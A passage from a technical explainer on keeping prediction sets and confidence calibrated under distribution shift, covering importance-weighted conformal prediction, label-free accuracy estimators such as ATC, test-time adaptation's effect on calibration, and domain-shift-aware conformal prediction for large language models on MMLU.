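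The test could therefore miss the foxes. Counting how often the prediction sets omit the true answer is a more sensitive check of coverage alone. The team would expect about 10 misses in 100 cases, and 20 would be more than three standard deviations above that. Neither check shows whether the problem comes from the weights or the label probabilities.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one threshold

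A 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a team uses the threshold from only one. The coverage of that threshold is fixed but unknown, and could be 87% or 92%, for example. Even with correct weights, about half of calibration sets give a threshold with coverage below 90%.

How far below depends largely on the chi-squared divergence of the shift, χ², which is the average squared weight over source inputs, minus 1. For the app it is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² − 1 = 0.56. With n calibration examples, the effective sample size is about n ÷ (1 + χ²). If the weights are unrelated to the scores, the standard deviation of the deployed coverage is about

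√[(1 + χ²) × α(1 − α) ÷ n].

The table gives this standard deviation in percentage points for a 90% target.

| Calibration examples | χ² = 0 | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 | χ² = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

With 2,000 calibration examples and a divergence of 4, about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 87% and 93%. To have a 95% chance of reaching at least 90% coverage, a team should raise its target to 92.5%, an increase of about 1.64 standard deviations.

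If the inputs with large weights also tend to have large scores, the table is too optimistic. Pournaderi gives a formula that allows for this and uses only the calibration data:

standard deviation ≈ √[Σ wᵢ² (cᵢ − (1 − α))²] ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the score of example i is at most the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the app has 1,000 calibration images, and its threshold covers 97% of day images and 83% of night ones. This formula gives 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 from the simpler one, so the team should aim for about 92.3%.

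A team that publishes prediction sets at several coverage levels needs a larger margin for all of them to reach their stated coverage at once. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and levels of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, Pournaderi found that at least one set fell short of its stated coverage in 74% of samples. Margins designed to give each level a 10% failure rate averaged 1.5 points and reduced this to 22%. A joint margin averaged 2.1 points and reduced it to 11%.

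Both formulas treat the weights as known, but coverage varies more when a team estimates them from a small target sample. In another of Pournaderi's simulations, with a quarter as many target inputs as calibration examples, the variance of coverage was 69% higher than with the true weights. A margin calculated without this extra variance failed in about 16% of samples instead of the intended 10%. Repeatedly resampling both data sets and refitting the weights gave a margin that failed in about 10%. This method works if the team has assumed the right form for the weights.

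A larger calibration set reduces the spread in coverage but does not correct wrong weights. In a simulation by Lou and Luo, an unweighted method that allows a 5% failure rate exceeded its error limit in 28% of trials with 10 calibration examples and in every trial with 250.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Pournaderi proves that the coverage error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate if and only if the chi-squared divergence is finite. The largest weight does not affect the rate.

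For example, suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of about 21, but the divergence is only 0.2, so the effective sample size falls by just a sixth. With 5,000 calibration examples and a 95% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.34 points if scores are unrelated to weights. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 points when the inputs with the largest scores also have the largest weights. If a normally distributed input instead shifts up by one standard deviation, its weight grows without limit as the input increases, but the divergence is only 1.7.

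Even a finite divergence can be too large for weighting to be practical. If the mean of each of 10 independent, normally distributed features shifts by half a standard deviation, 1 + χ² is about 12. With 20 such features it is about 148, and 2,000 weighted calibration examples are then only about as informative as 14 unweighted ones.

If the divergence is infinite, coverage still approaches its target, but more slowly. Suppose the chance that a weight exceeds t falls in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1 and 2. Pournaderi shows that the error then shrinks roughly as n^(−(1 − 1/p)), provided that scores stop depending on the weights when the weights are very large. For p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, instead of the usual four.

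The errors are also skewed, because one calibration example can hold much of the total weight. A low score on that example pulls the threshold down and reduces coverage, while a high score pushes the threshold up and makes the sets too large. In a simulation with p = 1.5 and an 80% target, nearly all the examples with extreme weights had low scores. Even with 16,000 calibration examples, one sample in twenty had coverage below 78.3%, although the median was 80.3%. Without a shift, that cutoff would be about 79.5%.

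The formula for the standard deviation does not apply when the divergence is infinite. A team cannot observe an infinite divergence, because the average squared weight in any finite sample is finite. But the divergence may be infinite if that average keeps rising as the team adds source inputs, or if it depends on just a few of them.

### Clipping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. This raises the effective sample size and stops a few examples from determining the threshold, but it also changes the implied target. Under the strongest shift in the robot experiment, Mittal and Gupta clipped the learned weights at 5. The effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but the distance between the true and implied targets rose from 0.9 to 18.7 points, and coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8%.

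A team that knows the true weights can allow for the coverage lost to clipping. In the subgroup example, clipping the weights at 1 moves the implied target by only 1 percentage point, because the subgroup is 1% of the target. A team that tolerates a 5% miss rate can therefore set the threshold for a 4% miss rate. If a shift affects much of the target, as in the robot experiment, the necessary allowance may exceed the permitted miss rate.

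A team that has to estimate the weights can calculate how much clipping changes them, but not how wrong they were before clipping. If it can put a lower and an upper limit on each true weight, it can instead choose the threshold cautiously, using the lower limits for scores at or below a candidate threshold and the upper limits for scores above it. Pournaderi proves that, if the limits are correct, the resulting threshold is never lower than the one the true weights would give. The prediction sets become larger as the limits move apart.

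### Guarantees for the deployed threshold

Like the PAC method for label shift, some methods for covariate shift guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the deployed threshold has enough coverage. Pournaderi describes one by Park and colleagues (2022), which uses rejection sampling, then finds a safe threshold from the remaining examples with an exact binomial calculation. The sampling keeps, on average, a fraction of the calibration set equal to 1 divided by the largest weight, which is only about 5% in the subgroup example.

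Pournaderi's alternative keeps every example and raises the coverage target. The increase depends mainly on the chi-squared divergence and on the average weight of the most heavily weighted target inputs. The table gives interval widths for the subgroup example, relative to weighted intervals with no safety margin. Each method aims for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

| Calibration examples | Raised target | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped weights |
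|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Raising the target coverage works well when the sample is large and heavily weighted subgroups are rare. Rejection sampling with clipped weights works better on small samples. Rejection sampling also gives narrower intervals when large weights are common in the target distribution.

Pournaderi also imposed covariate shifts on four real data sets, covering wine quality, abalone age, concrete strength and power-plant output. Rejection sampling with clipped weights fell short of 90% coverage in at most 3.1% of calibration samples. Its intervals were the narrowest among the valid methods, but still 8% to 51% wider than weighted intervals with no margin. All of these guarantees require pure covariate shift, and these tests used exact weights.

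### Doubly robust methods

Yang and colleagues use a second model to protect against errors in the weights. For a given threshold, this model predicts ĝ(x), the probability that the set for input x contains the true answer. The estimated coverage on the target is

(average of ĝ over target inputs) + (weighted average of c − ĝ over labelled source examples),

where c is 1 if the set contained the true answer and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the threshold at which this estimate reaches the coverage target. The second term corrects ĝ in the same way that prediction-powered monitoring corrects a model's error estimates, but it uses reweighted source labels instead of target labels.

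The threshold in the earlier example covers 98% of day images and 78% of night images, and its true coverage is 88%. If ĝ gives exactly these rates, its average over the target inputs is 88% and the correction is zero, even if the weights are wrong. If ĝ is 90% for every image but the weights are right, the correction is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 points, which brings the estimate from 90% to 88%.

If both the weights and ĝ are wrong, the estimate's error is the product of their errors. Suppose ĝ is 93% by day, which is 5 points too low, and 83% by night, which is 5 points too high. Suppose also that the weights imply 40% night images when the true share is 50%. The average of ĝ over the target is 88%, and the correction is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point, so the estimate is 89% when the true coverage is 88%. This 1-point error is the 10-point error in the mix times the 10-point error in the predicted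 gap between day and night.

This estimate improves if either model improves, so the method can tolerate moderate errors in both. However, its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite samples, so it does not guarantee exact coverage with, for example, 500 calibration examples. The method also requires pure covariate shift, because if the probabilities of labels given the inputs change, a model of coverage trained on source labels is also wrong.

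### Protection against every shift within a distance

A team that cannot estimate the weights can instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues (2024) developed such a method. According to Yang and colleagues, its prediction sets are approximately valid for every target distribution within a stated distance of the source.

For a limit on the chi-squared divergence, the worst case has a simple formula. If a threshold misses a fraction p of source cases and the divergence is at most ρ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its miss rate on the target to

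p + √[ρ × p(1 − p)].

The app's shift has a divergence of 0.56. To guarantee 90% coverage under every shift of that size, the threshold must cover at least 98.65% of source images. The threshold that gives 90% coverage on the actual target (97% of day images and 83% of night images) covers only 94.2% of source images. The extra coverage protects against shifts that did not happen and makes the prediction sets larger.

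In return, this approach needs no weights. It can also protect against changes in label probabilities if the limit applies to inputs and labels together. But unlabelled data cannot show whether that limit is large enough.

The calculation is even simpler with total variation distance, because the miss rate can rise by at most that distance. If a team tolerates a 5% miss rate and the distance is 2 percentage points, it can set an ordinary, unweighted threshold for a 3% miss rate. In a simulation of this case with 20,000 calibration examples, Pournaderi found that the resulting intervals were 15% wider than weighted intervals with no safety margin. Raising the coverage target of the weighted intervals widened them by only 7%. When the distance exceeds the permitted miss rate, the unweighted method has to include every candidate in the prediction set. In the robot experiment, the distance between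 source and target was 64 percentage points.

### A natural shift between countries

Most of these experiments create shift by resampling, which keeps label probabilities unchanged. Lou and Luo also tested a natural shift using PovertyMap, where a model predicts household wealth from satellite images of a country not in its training data. They estimated the weights from the model's internal representations of images kept separate from the calibration and test data.

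One method multiplies every calibration weight by a random number, recomputes the miss rate at each threshold, and repeats this many times. It then deploys a threshold whose miss rate is acceptable in at least 95% of the repetitions. The goal was at least 90% coverage in 95% of trials, each with a different split of the data.

| Method | Trials below 90% coverage | Mean coverage | Mean interval length |
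|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, Bayesian | 29.0% | 91.2% | 1.53 |
| Unweighted, high-confidence | 26.4% | 91.5% | 1.54 |
| Weighted, average guarantee | 18.7% | 91.7% | 1.51 |
| Lou and Luo | 1.6% | 94.1% | 1.72 |

Mean coverage was above 90% even without weights, so the failures would not have been visible from the average alone. Weighting reduced them without lengthening the intervals, but most of the improvement came from the safety margin, which made intervals 14% longer than those of the other weighted method. The trials all come from nine countries and are not independent, so the 1.6% is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent trials. Lou and Luo also excluded trials in which the source and target inputs overlapped too little, which left only 747 of the 1,800 trials for these nine countries.

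## Can accuracy be estimated and confidence rescaled from unlabelled data?

Importance weighting needs a good weight for every input. A simpler approach is to estimate one number, the model's accuracy on the target, and rescale the model's confidence to match. The estimate can come from the model's own confidence or from a comparison with other models.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in the same paper as their proof that no estimator works for every shift. It has two steps:

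1. On held-out source data, find the threshold at which the share of inputs with higher confidence equals the model's accuracy.
2. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence is above that threshold.

Suppose a model classifies ten source images with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.78, 0.56 and 0.48, and gets eight right. Eight of the confidences are above 0.75, so ATC can use 0.75 as its threshold. On ten target images, the confidences are 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44. Five are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%.

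ATC's accuracy estimate is right whenever the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it, even if the threshold does not separate correct answers from mistakes. ATC sets the threshold so that these numbers are equal on the source data and assumes that they stay equal on the target data.

An older method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. In the example, average confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.73, so the estimate is 80% − 9% = 71%. The method allows for a model that was already overconfident on the source, but it assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does, and under shift accuracy often falls further.

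Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple case where a model relies partly on a misleading feature. Suppose a model recognises boats partly by the water around them. It misclassifies 40% of images whose background conflicts with the object, and none of the others. If 10% of source images have such a conflict, the error rate is 4%. ATC's threshold is then set so that 4% of source images fall below it, all of them with conflicting backgrounds. If half the target images have a conflict, 20% fall below the threshold, which matches the 20% error rate. But if the objects also become harder to recognise, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

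All confidence-based estimates fail if the model makes more mistakes without becoming less confident. The invented model in the first section fell from 76.5% to 57% accuracy after deployment, but its confidences stayed the same, so ATC and difference of confidences would still estimate 76.5%.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two networks on the same task with different random choices and use the share of target inputs on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This method doesn't need confidences, but the team has to train a second network.

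*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) states that two randomly chosen networks disagree as often as one is wrong, on average, if the whole collection of networks is calibrated, meaning that the share voting for a class matches how often that class is correct. Suppose that, for a certain group of images, 80% of all the networks the team could train would answer "cat" and 20% "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the collection is calibrated, 80% of these images show cats and 20% show dogs, so a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%.

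If only half of these images show cats in the target data, the networks still disagree 32% of the time, but a randomly chosen network is now wrong half the time. More generally, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overestimates their accuracy.

The rate at which networks disagree can underestimate their error rate even without a shift. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports an error rate of about 68% for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained on different samples disagreed on about 70% of test images, close to the error rate, but networks that differed only in the order of their training examples disagreed on 59%.

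*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) tested the calibration condition with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on a shifted data set, and worse still on the images where the networks disagreed most. A team deploying a model can check this condition only with target labels, which it could use to measure the error rate directly.

### Errors in practice

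Garg and colleagues compared the three methods in 2022, after applying temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target | Difference of confidences | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
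| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Animals, new kinds within each class | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, but it was still off by 11 points when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of animal. Agreement did poorly on the reviews, perhaps because both models started from the same pretrained language model and so shared its mistakes.

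A team with labelled data from other shifts can fit a line relating the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy. On new kinds of animal, a line fitted to shifts involving the original kinds reduced the error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without this extra data.

A newer comparison gives a different ranking. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on 18 shifts, using networks saved at different stages of training. It included two newer kinds of estimator. One uses optimal transport to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities would have to change to become definite labels with the same class frequencies as the source data. The other, the paper's own method FRAP, uses a second model trained on a much broader range of data.

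FRAP rescales predictions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to resemble those of the deployed model. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. FRAP scores each input by how closely the deployed model's prediction matches this average, then applies ATC's threshold rule to the scores.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10, natural | ImageNet, natural | Satellite images | Digits | Average of 18 |
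|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 11.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| Agreement | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| ATC | 12.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 12.0 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 12.4 | 6.5 |

On digits, ATC was the best estimator in the first comparison but far worse than difference of confidences in the second. The two comparisons used different networks and saved checkpoints, so an estimator's record on one model is weak evidence of how it will do on another. FRAP with CLIP had the lowest error on only six of the 18 shifts. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, about the same as ATC's, so most of its advantage over ATC comes from the information in CLIP's predictions. A team whose images are unlike CLIP's training data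 will probably benefit less from FRAP.

Optimal transport relies on the source class frequencies, so its accuracy estimate can change when only the class frequencies have changed. It can still be useful when those frequencies are stable. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that most optimal-transport estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate and that they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes.

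Most of these tests involve one cause of shift at a time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in population and a fault in the data can occur together, which the usual assumptions don't allow for.

### Setting a temperature from an accuracy estimate

Once a team has estimated the model's accuracy on the target data, it can choose the temperature that makes the model's average confidence on that data equal the estimate. This needs no target labels. Penso uses this approach with an accuracy estimate based on source performance and the differences between source and target.

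Matching average confidence to accuracy does not calibrate each confidence level. Suppose a two-class model gives half its target predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and 70% of each half are correct. Average confidence is 80%. Matching it to a perfect accuracy estimate of 70% takes a temperature of about 1.73, which lowers the two confidences to 0.78 and 0.62. The average is now right, but the predictions that were calibrated at 0.7 are now underconfident, and ECE falls only from 10 to 8 percentage points.

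An error in the accuracy estimate also sets a minimum ECE. The ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all bins, and this average can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. If a team rescales confidence to match an estimate that is 10 points too high, the ECE will be at least 10 points. FRAP's average error of 6.5 points would therefore mean an average ECE of at least 6.5 points after rescaling, however well the temperature suits the model. Rescaling may still greatly improve the calibration of a model that is 30 points overconfident, but it would make a nearly calibrated model worse.

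### A formula for graph networks

A single temperature can correct every confidence level for one simple kind of model. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as users or products, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* analyses a linear version of these models with two equally common classes and many neighbours per node. The important quantity is homophily, the share of links that join nodes of the same class.

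If the model is calibrated on the source, a prediction with logit t has confidence σ(t), where σ converts log odds into a probability. After the shift, its chance of being correct is σ(κt), where

κ = [(2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ)] ÷ [(2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)].

Here h_s and h_t are the source and target homophily, and ρ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. When homophily falls towards one half, a node's neighbours give less evidence about its class, but the model still gives that evidence the same weight. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and ρ is 1, κ is 0.59, and predictions with 90% confidence are right only 79% of the time. Dividing every logit by 1 ÷ κ = 1.68 corrects confidence at every level, because the shift has weakened all the logits by the same factor.

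A team may not know the homophily of its unlabelled target graph. The paper's practical method therefore estimates accuracy twice, once with ATC and once from how often predictions change when the inputs or links change slightly. It takes the lower estimate and sets the temperature to match. On simulated graphs with noisier features, this reduced the ECE from 20.3% to 10.0%, while a temperature fitted with target labels reached 2.4%. On five real graphs with added noise, it did worse:

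| Graph | Uncorrected ECE | Source temperature | Label-free temperature | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% |
| Tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The label-free temperature increased the ECE on all five graphs. On Amazon-ratings, the method estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting ECE of 43% almost exactly matches this 43-point error. The last column shows that one temperature would have been enough on every graph if the accuracy estimate had been right.

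### Importance-weighted calibration

Under covariate shift, a team can instead fit the temperature to labelled source data that it has reweighted to resemble the target. It chooses the T that minimises

Σ w(xᵢ) × [−log p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where w(xᵢ) is the importance weight of source input xᵢ and p_T is the model's probability at temperature T. Ordinary temperature scaling is the case where all the weights are equal.

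For example, half of the animal app's predictions at a confidence of 0.8 are on bright pictures (90% correct) and half are on dim ones (70% correct). If nine in ten of these predictions are now on dim pictures, a dim picture has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 and a bright one has a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.8 × 70% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 90% = 72%, which is the true accuracy on the target.

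The method uses errors at every confidence level, which give more information than a single accuracy figure. But one temperature may still not correct every level, and the weights cause the same problems as they do for prediction sets.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* tests TransCal, an importance-weighted method, on digits. When the target was handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, TransCal reduced one network's ECE from 9.1% to 8.4%. When the source was handwritten digits and the target was photographs of house numbers, TransCal raised a different network's ECE from 61.9% to 63.7%, while fitting to target labels reduced it to 1.0%.

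### When covariate shift leaves calibration intact

Covariate shift does not always harm calibration, so a team may not have to match the whole input distribution. *Expectation Consistency Loss* shows that, under covariate shift, calibration at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the inputs that receive that confidence have the same average true probability of being classified correctly in the source and the target.

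If the app were right on 80% of the dim pictures and 80% of the bright pictures that it gave a confidence of 0.8, it would stay calibrated no matter how many dim pictures arrived. The paper gives an example with one numerical input whose average moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The model's output and the true class probabilities are both symmetric around zero, so inputs of 1 and −1 get the same confidence and have the same chance of belonging to each class. The shift changes how often each input appears but does not change the calibration error.

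The condition involves the true label probabilities, which the team doesn't know for the target. The paper's method trains an extra output layer on source labels to estimate them, then retrains the model to reduce the difference between source and target averages at each confidence level. A team with a fixed model therefore can't use it. On the house numbers, it reduced the ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, far better than TransCal but still poor. If the extra layer's estimates are wrong for the target inputs, the averages can match while the model remains miscalibrated.

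### Why training a model to be surer can make it overconfident

Test-time adaptation also changes the model, usually to improve accuracy. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), many methods build on Tent, a method from 2021 that minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. The entropy of one prediction is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

summed over the classes. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch of target inputs, Tent calculates the average entropy and slightly adjusts some of the network's parameters to reduce it. This can improve accuracy if the classes form separate groups, because lower entropy moves the boundaries between classes away from the crowded regions.

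But entropy doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on 100 pictures, and 60 of them show cats. Raising those probabilities to 0.9 halves the entropy but leaves the same 60 answers correct, so a calibrated model becomes 30 points overconfident. A model that put every input in the same class with complete certainty would have the lowest possible entropy.

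Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* by adapting CLIP to ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. They looked only at photographs where adaptation did not change the predicted class, so accuracy on them stayed the same.

| Adaptation method | Predictions unchanged | Rise in mean confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
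| TPS | 66% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tripled while Tent, which minimises entropy, adapted a network to noisy CIFAR-10 images. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that minimising entropy reduced it for both correct and incorrect predictions. Low entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs of the same method on blurred images ended with entropies of 0.247 and 0.241 but accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%.

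Minimising entropy does not always make a model overconfident, though. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied Tent, which minimises entropy, to two networks using images with artificial fog. One network stayed overconfident throughout and the other stayed underconfident, so Tent did not align confidence with accuracy in either case. To address this, they make small random changes to the network's last layer and give less influence to inputs whose predictions change.

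Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler repair that leaves the adapted model unchanged. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of a prediction, they raise that prediction's temperature until its entropy returns to its value before adaptation. With two classes, a prediction that went from 60% to 90% confidence returns to 60%. Across five adaptation methods and 15 data sets, this gave the lowest average ECE of the label-free and source-fitted corrections they compared. The method keeps any accuracy gained from adaptation, but it can only undo overconfidence that adaptation has added. If the original model was already overconfident on the target data, the corrected model will be too.

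### Scaling prediction sets by entropy

Entropy can also be used to enlarge prediction sets when a model becomes less certain. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, adjust split conformal prediction as follows:

1. Find the usual threshold on labelled source data. With the earlier example, a set contains every class that has a probability of at least 0.15.
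2. Calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for every target input. For 90% coverage, take the 90th percentile and call it u.
3. If u is greater than 1, multiply every class probability by u before comparing it with the threshold. A stronger version multiplies by u².

If u is 2, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.075, or 0.0375 in the stronger version. A second method, EACP, also adapts the model by minimising entropy as target data arrive. The table gives coverage and average set size for the stronger version of both methods, with a 90% coverage target.

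| Target | Unadjusted | Entropy scaling | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, a newer test set | 0.81, 2.5 classes | 0.91, 7.6 | 0.91, 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.50, 3.4 | 0.72, 23.3 | 0.80, 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 0.03, 3.4 | 0.27, 15.1 | 0.30, 10.1 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.84, 3.9 | 0.88, 5.5 | 0.89, 5.6 |
| Satellite images | 0.87, 6.2 | 0.96, 15.3 | 0.94, 16.4 |

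Both methods improve coverage in every row and come close to the target or exceed it on the milder shifts. Adaptation is most useful when images are badly corrupted. Under the heaviest random noise, coverage was 0.07 without adjustment, 0.38 with entropy scaling and 0.84 with EACP. When the type of corruption kept changing and its severity changed gradually, EACP's coverage averaged 0.88, but it was about 20 points off target in the worst run of 128 images.

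The main weakness of entropy scaling, as ImageNet-A shows, is that it barely enlarges the sets when the model is confidently wrong. Adaptation can make this worse because it lowers the entropy that the method uses as a warning. The scaling also does nothing when there are only two classes, as at the clinic, because the entropy of two probabilities never reaches 1 with natural logarithms.

Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their methods lose the statistical guarantee of conformal prediction. They chose the percentile and the two scaling rules because these worked well across their data sets, and they found that more severe shifts needed a stronger rule. A team without target labels can't measure how strong its rule should be. On the satellite images, the stronger rule made the prediction sets more than twice as large and gave more coverage than necessary, while on the artistic renditions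 it was still too weak.

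## Do these methods work for large language models?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It can act as a classifier if the user supplies the options, as with the Jev model. EM prior correction then works under the same conditions as before. Most people use language models without such a list, which breaks several assumptions behind the earlier methods.

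### Assumptions that fail

EM prior correction and BBSE estimate how often each class occurs, but answers to an open-ended question like "Why did the bridge collapse?" don't fall into a fixed set of classes. Conformal prediction checks every candidate answer, which is impossible when the answer could be any sentence. One answer can also have many wordings, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks uncertain even though both mean the same thing.

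Prompts have no obvious density to compare between source and target, because most long prompts occur only once. Importance weights from a classifier are also unreliable, because raw text, like a photograph, has so many features.

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, but temperature scaling needs logits, ATC needs a confidence, and entropy scaling needs a probability for every class. A team can instead ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and count how many match.

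Finally, the provider can change the model. The earlier methods use source data to learn how a fixed model's scores relate to its errors. After an update, those data describe the old model, even if the prompts and right answers haven't changed.

### Weighting prompts by their embeddings

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing density, but its method, DS-CP, still needs a list of candidate answers.

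1. Run every source and target prompt through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (384 in the main experiment). Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Train the usual source-or-target classifier on these embeddings to get an importance weight for each calibration prompt.
3. Add one more weight, λ, at an infinite score. By default, λ is the largest weight of any calibration prompt.
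4. Find the threshold from the weighted scores and use it for every target prompt.

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction assigns the new prompt's weight to an infinite score. Suppose 500 calibration questions have a total weight of 500, the largest single weight is 20, and a new prompt has a weight of 100. The infinite score then has 100 ÷ 600 = 17% of the total weight, which is more than 10%, so the 90% prediction set contains every answer. DS-CP uses the largest calibration weight instead, which reduces the share to 20 ÷ 520 = 4% and makes the threshold finite.

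This makes the sets more useful, but it removes the safeguard that returned every answer for inputs unlike anything in the source. The remaining protection depends on the effective sample size. Lin and colleagues prove a formula which implies that 90% sets contain every answer if the effective sample size is below 9, and that the threshold is always finite if that size is at least 81.

DS-CP also loses the exact guarantee. Its coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of distances, one for each calibration prompt. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when that prompt's score is swapped with the target prompt's score. The distances are small if the model's scores behave similarly on the target prompt and the heavily weighted source prompts. They are usually above zero even when the weights are correct, and a team cannot calculate them without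 target labels.

### The MMLU experiment

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Their version has about 10,000 questions in 17 subjects, with six possible answers per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, with 16 open models from families such as Llama 2 and Falcon. The coverage target was 90%.

With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models had more than half of the pairs below it. DS-CP raised the median coverage of all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target. The prediction sets became larger, by an amount the paper calls modest. The paper shows coverage and set sizes only in charts.

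Coverage rose most for the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction did worst and hardly changed where that method already worked. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that DS-CP corrects for the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set. But λ can produce the same pattern. A large shift makes the weights more unequal, which increases λ's share of the total and raises the threshold. In the example above, the threshold must cover 468 ÷ 500 = 93.6% of the calibration weight instead of 90%. When the researchers reduced λ, coverage could fall short under large shifts, so some of the improvement comes from this higher target. The paper does not compare DS-CP with ordinary conformal sets of the same average size, which would show how much the weights contribute.

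### Is covariate shift plausible between subjects?

The label probabilities for a given exam question almost always stay the same after a shift. A physics question, for example, has the same right answer in any exam. The exceptions are questions whose answers change over time, such as who leads a country.

Overlap is the harder condition to meet. If a team calibrates on law and deploys on physics, the source contains no physics questions, just as the animal app's source contained no thermal images. Embeddings can hide this problem because a law question about speed limits may be embedded close to a physics question about speed.

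Replacing prompts with embeddings also changes the assumption, because the model's scores must now have the same distribution on source and target questions that share an embedding. An embedding may contain a lot of information about a question's topic but little about its difficulty. A team that calibrates on school physics and deploys on graduate physics could therefore get weights that look reasonable and still lose coverage.

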